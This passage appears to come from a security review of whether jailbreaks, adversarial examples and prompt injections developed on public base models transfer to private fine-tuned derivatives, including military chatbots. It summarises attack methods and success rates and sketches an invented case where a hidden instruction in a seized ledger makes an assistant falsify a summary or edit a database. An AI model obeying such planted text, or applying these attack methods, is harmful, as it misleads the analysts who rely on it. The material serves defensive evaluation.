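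### Evidence from text classifiers

Attackers have less room to alter text than images, because software can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount but has to replace whole characters or words in a sentence. The two main studies of text classifiers seem to disagree about whether attacks transfer, mostly because they measured different things.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied ten pairs of Hugging Face models, where one model in each pair was fine-tuned from the other. They attacked the models with six methods, such as replacing important words with synonyms. They report that weaknesses carried over from the base to the derivative at an average rate of 78.57%, although their introduction gives 71.3%.

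The 78.57% is probably the success rate of new attacks on the derivative, built from the same original texts for which an attack on the base had succeeded. It is probably not the share of altered texts that fooled the base and then also fooled the derivative. The study's wording is ambiguous, but it describes the vulnerable samples as original texts and compares the 78.57% with a success rate of 58.24% on an ordinary set of texts. That comparison makes the most sense if the researchers built new attacks.

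If so, knowing where the base was weak raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. That still helps an attacker, but only one with access to the derivative, because these methods use feedback from the model they are attacking. Someone outside a closed network would not get that feedback.

The test data was also a poor fit for some of the models. It consisted entirely of English-language reviews of films and products, but the models included one that detects harassment in Spanish and two that classify Japanese text. Some of these models' errors may have had little to do with the attacks.

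In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched RoBERTa, a public language model, for trigger phrases, short strings of words that disrupt a model's predictions wherever they appear. They then inserted these phrases into texts and gave the texts to classifiers derived from RoBERTa, without adjusting the phrases to the new models.

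The result depended on how the researchers had turned RoBERTa into a classifier. When they used ordinary fine-tuning, adding a new output layer and training the whole model, five-word triggers changed about 9% of correct answers on average, while random words changed about 7%. Three-word triggers did slightly worse than random words.

The other method kept the model's original task of filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model might complete "It was ___" with "good" or "bad". With this method, the best set of triggers changed 49.9% of correct answers, compared with about 18% for random words. An attack counted as successful if any one of three triggers worked.

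Xu and colleagues compared the internal values that each classifier uses to choose its answer. Ordinary fine-tuning had moved these values far from where they were in RoBERTa, and the triggers barely shifted them. The triggers still shifted them a lot in the fill-in-the-blank classifiers. This fits the margin argument, since the triggers started with little strength in the ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers and more in the fill-in-the-blank ones.

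The triggers also changed about 41% of answers in fill-in-the-blank classifiers built on BERT, a different public model. So some of this weakness may come from patterns that many language models learn from similar web text. An attacker might succeed fairly often even after guessing the wrong base model.

### What strengthens or weakens transfer

Fine-tuning that changes the base model more should weaken an attack, and the evidence mostly supports this. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, the average success rates against full fine-tuning and LoRA differed by less than one percentage point for two of the three base models. The exception was DINO, which learned from unlabeled photographs. After the researchers adapted it to read house numbers, the attack succeeded 78% of the time against the LoRA version and 37% of the time against the fully fine-tuned one. Reading house numbers is very different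 from recognizing objects in photographs, so full fine-tuning probably had to change DINO's features much more. Xu and colleagues also found that their triggers became weaker when the classifiers were trained on more examples.

Agencies have good reasons to keep fine-tuning updates small. EdgeRunner AI got its best results at a very low learning rate, which may also have made attacks built on the base model more likely to work on the fine-tuned one.

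Attacks also tend to transfer better when the base model and its derivative do similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared two starting points for a network that reads handwritten digits, one trained on other handwritten digits and the other on house numbers. Starting from the handwriting model gave better accuracy, but attacks built on that model also transferred better. An agency that picks the public model best suited to its work may therefore be picking the one most useful to an attacker. A military chatbot does much the same job as its base, answering written questions, while a model retrained to sort engine faults into categories has changed much more.

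Replacing the output layer hinders attacks that aim at a particular output. If the base model sorts pictures into animals and the derivative sorts them into vehicles, an attack meant to produce the label "cat" has no matching label in the derivative. The CLIP attack and the Downstream Transfer Attack avoid this problem by disrupting the underlying features, which the new layer still has to use. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach with text and failed, probably partly because they used the same few words for every text, while the image attacks could tailor thousands of pixels to each picture. Chatbots such as Defense Llama and EdgeRunner 20B still produce text one token at a time, so they don't get the protection of a replaced output layer.

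Training aimed at security can protect derivatives from these attacks much more than ordinary fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights in a way that counters the attack. In one test, *Downstream Transfer Attack* used a base model whose developers had trained it on attack images before release. The attack's success rate fell below 30% on fully fine-tuned derivatives and below 45% on LoRA derivatives, which were still easier to attack by nearly 10 percentage points.

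This defense worked less well for Zhou and colleagues. Training their public encoder on attack images weakened the invisible pattern only slightly, and a stronger version of the pattern overcame the defense. The visible patches worked as well as before. The two teams used different models and attacks, so it is hard to say how much protection an agency should expect from a hardened base model.

Researchers are still looking for a defense that lasts. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to harden an encoder once so that the protection carries over to many later uses, without reducing accuracy on normal images. Developers can also fine-tune language models to ignore planted instructions, which can make attacks on agents less likely to succeed.

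## How often jailbreak prompts carry over to fine-tuned language models

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether jailbreaks still work on a chatbot after fine-tuning. They developed jailbreak prompts using public chat models, then tried them on fine-tuned versions whose weights the simulated attacker never saw. With a standard method, 9% to 40% of the prompts worked on both the base model and its fine-tuned versions, depending on the base model. A method designed to make prompts carry over to fine-tuned versions raised that share to between 63% and 89%.

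The targets were all laboratory models. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of a system in military use.

### How the test worked

Tan and colleagues first posted their study on December 14, 2025, and have since revised it. The main experiments start from eight released chat models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Baichuan2 7B and two generations of Qwen 7B.

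The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five public datasets, producing 40 derivatives. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol contain programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but that hardly happened here. The derivatives refused nearly all harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, as the base models had, so the later successes came from the jailbreaks.

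For the main test, the team took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of things a chat model should refuse to help with, such as building a bomb. Each attack method turned these requests into jailbreak prompts. Another language model then classified each answer as clearly harmful or not. Vague or very short answers did not count.

The researchers scored each attack by its transfer success rate (TSR), the share of prompts that succeed on both the base and the derivative:

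$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{\text{base}}(x_i)\,J_{\text{derivative}}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ prompts, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds that model's answer harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 only when both answers are harmful, so a prompt that works only on the derivative doesn't count. If 45 of 100 prompts work on the base and 24 of those also work on the derivative, the TSR is 24%.

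Two people also read 50 of the answers that the judge had counted as successes, all from one derivative of Llama 2 7B. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and vague or incomplete content in the other 13. About a quarter of the reported successes might therefore be of little use to an attacker. They didn't read any answers that the judge had counted as failures, so their check can't show how many successes the judge missed.

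### Ordinary transfer

The simplest way to attack a hidden derivative is to run an existing jailbreak method on the base and try the resulting prompt on the derivative. Tan and colleagues did this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient method described earlier. They also ran GCG directly on the derivatives' own weights, which an outsider would not have. The table gives the average success rate over five derivatives of each base, along with results for the researchers' own guided method.

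| Base model | GCG, using only the base | GCG, using the derivative's weights | Guided method, without the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
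| Baichuan2 7B | 39.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% |

GCG had between about half and two-thirds fewer successes without access to the fine-tuned model's weights. An agency that keeps its weights private therefore gets some protection from this method.

The transfer rates are low partly because GCG often fails on the base model itself. It succeeded on 45% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 34% against Llama 3 8B. Of the prompts that worked on the base, roughly 54% and 36%, respectively, also worked on the fine-tuned model. An attacker would test prompts on the base first and discard the failures, so these higher rates are closer to the odds that a prompt used in an actual attack would work.

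Other existing methods transferred better than GCG on some models. AutoDAN, which repeatedly rewrites a readable prompt and keeps the best versions, had a transfer rate of 78.6% on derivatives of DeepSeek 7B but only 2.8% on derivatives of Llama 2 13B. SCAV, which uses the model's internal activations, reached 36.8% on derivatives of Llama 3 8B, about three times GCG's rate. An attacker who picked the best existing method for each base model would have had transfer rates from about 26% to 79%. GCG's results alone understate what an attacker could do with existing methods.

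### Predicting which prompts will carry over

Tan and colleagues found that they could often tell from the base model alone whether a jailbreak would still work after fine-tuning. They ran jailbreak prompts through the base model and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then tried the same prompts on several practice models fine-tuned from the base and noted which prompts worked.

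With this data they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w\cdot h + b$$

The activations are $h$, the learned weights are $w$, and $b$ is a constant. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the prompt will transfer. A real layer has thousands of activations. If a layer had only two, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights were 0.5 and −1 with a constant of −1, the score would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe would predict transfer.

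The team tested the probe on a derivative excluded from its training. For models derived from Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose through the early layers and settled at around 75% from about the 15th layer onward. It stayed near that level when the excluded derivative was the mathematics model and none of the derivatives used to train the probe had been fine-tuned for mathematics. Guessing would be right half the time if the test had equal numbers of prompts that did and did not transfer, as a related test in the same study did.

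The researchers' explanation is that safety training affects a limited part of a model's internal representation, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves that part mostly intact. A prompt that pushes the base model's activations far outside that part would then do the same in the fine-tuned model. This resembles the margin argument, which holds that attacks that succeed by a wide margin are more likely to still work after fine-tuning.

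The probe's 75% accuracy may overstate how much the base model reveals about transfer. The "no transfer" group should contain only prompts that worked on the base model but failed on a derivative. The study's description doesn't specify whether the group also included prompts that had failed on the base model. If it did, some of the accuracy could come just from recognizing weak jailbreaks.

### What the guided method adds

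The researchers' own attack, Probe-Guided Projection, searches for prompts that jailbreak the base model and also shift its activations in the direction that the probes associate with transfer. The attacker trains the probes on practice models fine-tuned from the same base and needs nothing from the real target.

Its transfer rates were higher than GCG's because it jailbroke the base model more often and more of its successful prompts then carried over to the fine-tuned models.

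| Base model | Method | Worked on the base | Worked on both | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 45% | 24.4% | about 54% |
| Llama 2 7B | Guided | 87% | 69.6% | about 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 34% | 12.4% | about 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | Guided | 96% | 75.8% | about 79% |

The shares in the last column are approximate because the success rates on the base models come from a separate test. Across the eight base models, about 36% to 56% of GCG's successful prompts carried over to the fine-tuned models, compared with 67% to 89% for the guided method. The guided method is also better at jailbreaking the base models, which accounts for much of its gain over GCG, and more than half of it for Llama 3 8B.

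Two more complex probes predicted success slightly better than the linear probe (81% and 83%, compared with 77%), but attacks guided by them succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. These probes had apparently found patterns that accompany success without causing it. The attack results are therefore better evidence than accuracy that the linear probe found patterns that do cause success.

The attacker doesn't need many practice models. Against one derivative of Llama 2 7B, the guided method succeeded 59% of the time with one practice model, 65% with two and 67% with three. The practice models' training data did not have to resemble the target's either. When the target was a programming model, the attack did slightly better with no programming models among the practice models (76%) than with one (72%), a difference small enough to be chance. An outsider who can't imitate an agency's classified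 training data may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than expected.

### Why the white-box results are not an upper limit

On AdvBench, the guided method beat GCG for all eight bases, even though GCG used the derivatives' own weights. The two methods differ in quality, so this doesn't show that having less access helps an attacker. Anyone with the derivative's weights could run the guided method on them, or use the base's weights as well.

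In the same study, AutoDAN with the derivative's weights succeeded every time on DeepSeek 7B derivatives, compared with 89% for the guided method. It also did better than the guided method on derivatives of both Qwen models and Baichuan2. The ranking of the methods also depends on which requests are used. For Llama 3 8B, GCG with the derivative's weights reached only 34.8% on AdvBench but 70% on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, where the guided method reached 67%.

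Comparing the same method at different levels of access gives a better estimate of how much secrecy helps. On Llama 2 7B, the guided method succeeded on 87% of requests against the base itself. Against hidden derivatives it averaged 69.6%, which rose to 79.4% when Tan and colleagues let it learn from the derivatives' answers. Hiding the derivative therefore lowered the success rate by about 10 to 17 percentage points, a relative drop of about 12% to 20%. GCG's drop from 47.4% to 24.4%, or about half, would suggest a much larger effect.

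### LoRA, preference training and compression

Agencies may not use full fine-tuning, and they often modify a model again before deploying it. Tan and colleagues repeated the guided attack on several versions of the Alpaca derivatives. The averages below cover all eight base models.

| Version of the derivative | Average TSR | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.1% | 62% to 83% |
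| LoRA | 77.0% | 66% to 85% |
| Full fine-tuning, then preference training | 66.9% | 54% to 76% |
| Full fine-tuning, compressed to 8 bits | 76.3% | 62% to 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, compressed to 4 bits | 73.5% | 57% to 82% |

The attack worked about as well on LoRA derivatives as on fully fine-tuned ones. The LoRA additions were only about 0.06% of the model's parameters. The average success rate was two points higher on LoRA derivatives, but this difference means little because each result for a single base comes from 100 requests, which gives a rate near 70% a margin of error of about nine points either way. LoRA derivatives were also slightly easier to attack in the image studies.

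Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on smaller hardware. A laptop system like EdgeRunner 20B may depend on it. Quantization made no consistent difference to the attack, probably because rounding the weights barely changes how the model represents a prompt.

Preference training was the only change that clearly helped the defender. It trains a model to give answers that people, or a model imitating their ratings, prefer. It lowered the transfer rate for every base model, by about eight points on average. Defense Llama also went through preference training, but the effect could be quite different because Scale AI used it to teach a writing style and wanted fewer refusals.

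The researchers also varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for one derivative of Llama 2 7B. The transfer rate stayed roughly the same within the range they tried.

### Does the attacker need to know the base?

Knowing the base model helps an attacker, but how much depends on the attack. Tan and colleagues tested a variant of GCG that builds each prompt on two models at once, in this case Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a derivative of Llama 2. The prompts worked on 40.2% of requests against other Llama 2 7B derivatives, compared with 24.4% for GCG using the base alone. They worked on only 1.4% of requests against derivatives of Llama 3 8B and 0.6% against derivatives of Llama 2 13B, so for this method, identifying the right family but the wrong size was nearly useless.

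The guided method depended much less on using the target's own base. The team built prompts on each of the eight bases and tried them on Alpaca derivatives of the others. Many of these pairs had transfer rates above 60%. Prompts built on Llama 3 8B and the two Qwen models worked on a wide range of targets, while those built on Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% on derivatives of other models. The target's own base usually gave the best result. One exception was Qwen 7B, whose prompts worked better on the DeepSeek derivative than on Qwen 7B's own derivative.

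One baseline attack uses no knowledge of the base model and instead translates the harmful requests into other languages, in which a model's safety training may be weaker. It succeeded 25.4% of the time on derivatives of Llama 2 13B, compared with 9.4% for GCG prompts built on the correct base. Elsewhere it did worse than GCG or about the same. These multilingual figures need some caution because the averages for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B are identical to the decimal on all three sets of harmful requests in the study, which suggests a copying error in one of the columns.

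*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of sharing weights from the effect of sharing training data. The researchers used 75 small base models, three trained on each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection started from different random weights and read the data in a different order. The researchers then gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 chat models.

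In one experiment, researchers sent each model about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. Two chat models made from the same base had almost identical patterns of failure, with a correlation of 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect match. For models from separate training runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. The similarity between the two chat models came mostly from their shared starting weights.

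For an attacker, the difference is smaller than those correlations suggest. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked about as often on a model from the same base as on the original model, about 7% less often on a model from another run, and about 8% less often on a model trained on other data. The exact base mattered more for choosing the single best attack. Of the 91 jailbreak templates in the study, the best one for a given model was also the best for another model from the same base 67% of the time, compared with 27% for a model from a separate run on the same data.

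These models had at most 1 billion parameters. Models paired from the same base differed only in the order of their safety examples, so they were more alike than a public model and an agency's derivative would be. The team also counted any answer other than a refusal as a failure, even if it contained nothing harmful.

Their results also suggest that an attacker can't use a published training recipe in place of published weights. The team retrained one base model from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, but on its own computers. Chat models made from this copy matched the original's pattern of failures barely better than models from any other run on that data. Tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic were apparently enough to change the course of training. If larger models behave the same way, publishing the data and code but withholding the weights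 would expose derivatives much less than publishing the weights.

An agency can still gain some protection by concealing which base model it used. GCG would lose most of its effectiveness if the attacker guessed the wrong base, but the guided method would lose less. Someone able to query the fine-tuned model could probably identify its base anyway. Chang and colleagues identified a model's base among all 75 candidates 98% of the time from the model's responses to 50 random jailbreak prompts, even though every candidate had received the same safety training.

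### Findings from other studies

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments in *One Leak Away*, but several studies have tested related ideas.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 public models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers measured how similar two models were by giving both 10,000 harmless prompts and checking whether they treated the same prompts as close to one another. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, but jailbreaks never transferred poorly between highly similar models.

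This supports the idea that a derivative stays vulnerable as long as it represents prompts much as its base does. However, the study was not designed to compare bases with their derivatives, and it doesn't give a success rate for that case.

Angell and colleagues then made one model more similar to another by training it on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks developed on the trained model became more effective against the model that supplied the answers. A foreign service that obtained many of an agency model's routine answers might use them in the same way to improve its practice models. However, this training had almost no effect on similarity when the two models came from the same family, so it might add little for an attacker who starts from the right base.

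Their warning about automated judges applies to this whole field. In their experiments, weaker judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak when the model had neither refused nor said anything harmful, which considerably overstated transfer. Tan and colleagues used a stricter judge and checked some of its decisions by hand, though only for one derivative.

Results are more mixed for models that read images. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that image jailbreaks built on a public base model often failed once a developer had fully fine-tuned it. They transferred better when the researchers imitated the effects of fine-tuning while building the attack. Tan and colleagues adapted this technique to text, but it succeeded only 13% to 40% of the time, so image techniques may not carry over to text.

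*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found partial transfer only between very similar models. Jailbreaks developed by attacking eight similar models together were far more effective, scoring close to the maximum on most targets. One target, which had gone through two stages of training, resisted even this attack. Practicing on several models can therefore help an attacker a lot, but a change in the training process may sometimes stop the transfer.

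*ThinkTrap* (2025) comes closest to a contrary finding. Its attack prompts make a model generate extremely long outputs, which ties up the computer running it. The prompts transferred poorly between models in the same family but well between models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek R1 outputs, including models built on Llama and Qwen. For this kind of attack, the fine-tuning data seemed to matter more than the base model. But models in the same family don't necessarily share weights, so the result doesn't rule out transfer from a base model to a model fine-tuned from it.

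Many developers now fine-tune on text that other language models have written, as EdgeRunner AI did. A derivative might pick up weaknesses from the model that wrote its training data as well as from its base, though nobody has shown this for EdgeRunner 20B. If the model that wrote the data is also public, an attacker can test jailbreak prompts on both models' weights.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, attacked merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of several derivatives of one base. They report consistently high success on merged models the attacker had not seen. Two of the researchers also worked on *One Leak Away*, so this is not an independent replication. The researchers suggest that merging itself disturbs a model's refusals. If so, the same attack might do worse on an ordinary derivative. Their transfer success rate counts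 any prompt that works on the target, whether or not it works on the base, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in *One Leak Away*.

### How far the results apply to military models

Tan and colleagues also tried three models smaller than those in the main test, starting at 1.1 billion parameters, and two with 70 billion. The guided method averaged about 59% on derivatives of Llama 2 70B and 55% on derivatives of Llama 3 70B. Both figures are lower than those for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions, but still high enough to be useful to an attacker. The researchers tested only LoRA fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter models, not full fine-tuning.

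All of these bases date from 2024 or earlier, and they don't include gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 or Gemma 4, the models named as the bases for EdgeRunner 20B and Centurion III. A model such as gpt-oss reasons at length before it answers, so it might detect a jailbreak that an older chat model would follow, but it might also fail in new ways.

The amount of training differs too. The laboratory derivatives were trained on 8,000 to 80,000 examples, in a single pass. EdgeRunner 20B's training went through at least 200 times as many, although its much lower learning rate would offset some of this difference. The tests that varied the training settings favor the attacker, but they covered one small dataset and can't show what happens after training at EdgeRunner 20B's scale.

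The team also trained the practice derivatives with the same settings as the targets. For most systems, a real attacker would have to guess those settings.

The choice of requests may be the largest obstacle to applying these results to a military model. Every success rate depends on the model refusing the plain request. The developer of Defense Llama removed some refusals on purpose, so a high score on AdvBench would partly reflect what the developer intended. A more useful test would use requests that the agency still wants its model to refuse, such as requests for help getting around access controls. Testers would also have to check whether the agency's fine-tuning had strengthened those refusals, since none of the five datasets in the main test was meant to do that.

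## Planted instructions in documents and attacks on agents

A foreign intelligence service can get a prompt injection into a closed network by writing something that the system will read, whereas someone inside has to type a jailbreak. The injection alters the system's answer, which then reaches the person the service wants to mislead.

An attacker can also plant an instruction that no model is trained to refuse, such as leaving a paragraph out of a summary. That request isn't dangerous in itself, and users make it every day. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives little protection against such injections.

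### From a captured document to a false summary

Suppose a foreign intelligence service supports a militia and expects soldiers to seize one of the militia's laptops. The service leaves a shipping ledger on the laptop, with an instruction for an AI system hidden among the entries. After the soldiers seize the laptop, an analyst loads the ledger into an assistant built on a public model and asks for a summary. The hidden instruction tells the assistant to leave out one warehouse. If the assistant is an agent, the instruction could instead tell it to change the warehouse's location in a shared database.

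The attack in this invented example has to get through six steps.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Someone copies the ledger onto the network | Nobody finds the file or thinks it worth loading |
| Conversion | Software turns the file into text | The software drops hidden text or misreads characters |
| Selection | The assistant passes the planted text to the model | The assistant picks other passages from the file |
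| Screening | Any filter lets the text through | The filter flags it |
| Compliance | The model obeys the planted text | The model ignores it or mentions it to the analyst |
| Effect | The analyst trusts the summary, or the tool call goes through | The analyst checks the ledger, or the agent lacks permission |

A false summary is easier to induce than a tool call, because the model only has to omit a line, while a tool call needs the right tool and exactly the right details. Stealing information would be harder still, because an agent on a closed network may have no way to send anything out.

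Several weak points in a row can protect a system fairly well even if none of them is strong. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would work about 12% of the time. But the adversary can plant more than one ledger. With ten, the chance that at least one works would be

$$1-(1-0.7^6)^{10} \approx 0.71$$

This overstates the benefit of repetition. The same filter and model would process all ten ledgers, so they would tend to fail together, and each one gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

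### Tests on simulated agents

Most laboratory tests cover only the compliance step, sometimes with part of the last one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how often planted text made an agent carry out the attacker's chosen action. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated workplaces where agents handle office files and email, bank accounts, travel bookings or Slack messages. Each of the 80 tests, 20 per workplace, combined an ordinary user request with an instruction planted in something the agent would read. Software then checked whether the agent took the action, so a promise to send an email didn't count as a successful attack.

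They compared two ways of writing injections. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient method used in the jailbreak studies, needs the target's weights. It surrounds the attacker's instruction with tokens that usually look like gibberish. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only the target's responses. In TAP, one language model writes readable injections, another scores how the agent reacted to each, and the first rewrites the most promising ones.

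With each method, the team made some injections for a single known task and others, called universal, for many tasks. A universal injection is more realistic for a planted document, since the attacker can't know what the analyst will ask. The main targets were Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.

| Method | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | Under 1% |
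| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Since GPT-5's weights aren't public, its GCG results come from injections built on open-weight models. TAP worked on GPT-5 directly.

TAP, which does not use the weights, did almost twice as well on Qwen3-4B. But Universal GCG did at least as well as TAP in the office workplace, which was also the hardest of the four to attack. The office workplace is the closest to an analyst's assistant, so the overall averages may overstate both TAP's advantage and the effectiveness of injections in general against such a system.

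Success rates against GPT-5 were low, but over repeated attempts, universal TAP injections worked at least once on 30% of the task combinations. GPT-5 mostly ignored injections written as orders from an administrator, which often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal parts of the document, such as payment details in a bill. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss such text, and so might a person skimming a captured ledger. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, which gave the user a chance to stop the attack.

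TAP's success depends heavily on the model that writes the injections. When the team replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the universal success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write injections, and it occasionally wrote ones that included a warning to the target not to trust them.

### Transfer within and across model families

Hofer and colleagues then tested GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. (They count eight targets because they include Qwen3-4B itself.) This test used 20 task combinations on which the attack had already worked at least once, so the success rates for Qwen3-4B are higher than in the main test.

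| Target | Injections for one task | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Universal injections kept 47% to 76% of their success when transferred to other Qwen models, while injections written for one task kept 35% to 40%. Very little of that success carried over to other model families. The team concludes that family matters more than size, because the attack still worked on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger than the source model.

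However, the test can't fully separate the effect of model family from that of model strength. All four models outside the family are closed products from leading developers, and GPT-5 resisted most injections even when TAP targeted it directly. The case for a family effect would be much stronger if the injections had also failed on a small open-weight model from another developer, but the study didn't try them on one.

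None of the seven targets is a derivative of Qwen3-4B. The larger Qwen models are related to it but have different dimensions and their own weights. A private derivative keeps much more of its base, which should help the attacker. Chang and colleagues found that chat models made from the same base failed on almost the same jailbreaks, but didn't test injections.

### What the base is worth to the attacker

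The base weights seem less valuable given these results, since TAP did better without any weights. Gradients, the main thing weights add, hardly helped GCG either. In two of the workplaces, ordinary GCG succeeded about 25% of the time, while a version that proposed replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time.

But TAP uses the target's responses to refine its prompts, which an outsider can't get from an agent on a closed network. The random version of GCG still uses the model's own probabilities to decide which changes to keep. A downloaded base model provides both responses and probabilities. The attacker can build a mock assistant around it, feed it test documents and watch what it does.

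This practice takes little computing time. A TAP run took about 0.6 hours on average for one task and 2.4 hours for a universal injection. GCG took about 1.5 and 21.9 hours, respectively, on a high-end Nvidia chip.

The mock assistant would differ from the real one in ways the attacker can't see. Hofer and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the agent's tools and how the system formats its prompts, but a foreign service would have to guess both. Wrong guesses about the user's task may matter less, at least on weak models. The team left travel bookings out when it built the universal injections. On Qwen3-4B, the TAP versions still worked nearly as well on travel tasks as on familiar ones, but on GPT-5 they never worked on travel tasks.

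The study tested transfer between models only for GCG, so it's unclear whether TAP injections developed against a base model would work on its derivatives. They might transfer better than GCG's gibberish, because many models tend to follow text that looks like an instruction.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, offer some support for this. They trained a classifier on an open-weight model's activations to recognize promising prompts, much as Tan and colleagues did with jailbreaks, and used it to choose which rewordings to keep. They did not query the target models during the search. The finished prompts succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five models, and 36.6% of the time on tasks left out of the training.

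That average overstates the method's effectiveness, because two of the five targets are the models that Li and colleagues used to build the prompts, and two more are earlier versions of those models. The attacker was also the user in these tests, and user messages are where a model normally receives instructions. Text hidden in a document has to override the user's actual request.

### Training a model to resist injections

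An agency can also fine-tune its model to ignore planted instructions. Two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign, mark one part of the input as instructions and another as data, then train the model on examples with instructions planted in the data. StruQ trains the model to answer the real request. SecAlign trains it to prefer an answer to the real request over one that obeys the planted text.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, attacked three chat models with and without this training. The planted instruction was to output one fixed word, and the attack succeeded if the answer began with it. The table gives the share of 50 inputs on which each attack worked.

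| Model | No defense, ordinary GCG | StruQ, ordinary GCG | SecAlign, ordinary GCG | SecAlign, with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 26% | 6% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 88% | 18% | 96% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 98% | 48% | 32% | 84% |

Security training greatly weakened the ordinary attack, though StruQ barely protected Mistral. The StruQ result for Llama 3 is uncertain because the study gives it as 26% in one place and 42% in another. Letting GCG run as long as the checkpoint attack raised its success rate against the SecAlign version of Llama 3 only from 6% to 12%.

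Yang and colleagues explain this with a version of the margin argument. Security training penalizes obeying planted text, so each training step tends to make the attacker's chosen answer less probable.

Ordinary GCG ran on the defended model's own weights in these tests, an advantage an outsider lacks. An injection built on the undefended base would probably do worse. The team measured how far injections drew the finished model's attention from the user's request to the planted text. Injections built on the base model, or on versions from the first few stages of security training, had only a mild effect.

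### Why checkpoints help, and who has them

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. An auditor who has them can first find an injection that works on the base model, which is easy to attack. The auditor then adapts it to each later checkpoint in turn, until it works on the finished model despite the defenses added during training. Neighboring checkpoints are so similar that each step usually requires only small changes to the injection.

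The attack succeeds less often with fewer of these intermediate checkpoints. In a smaller test on the SecAlign version of Llama 3, it succeeded on all 20 inputs with 102 checkpoints, on half of them with 19, and on a fifth with five.

The public base is in effect the first checkpoint, and the only one an outsider can download. The others are on the developer's training computers, and the developer can deploy the finished model without releasing them. If the derivative is private, the outsider doesn't have the finished weights either.

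An agency or contractor that keeps its checkpoints can run a much harder test than its adversaries can. The main audit of Llama 3 used the same 102 checkpoints. The smaller test took an average of 3,077 steps per input at about three seconds each, or around two and a half hours per input on a data-center chip.

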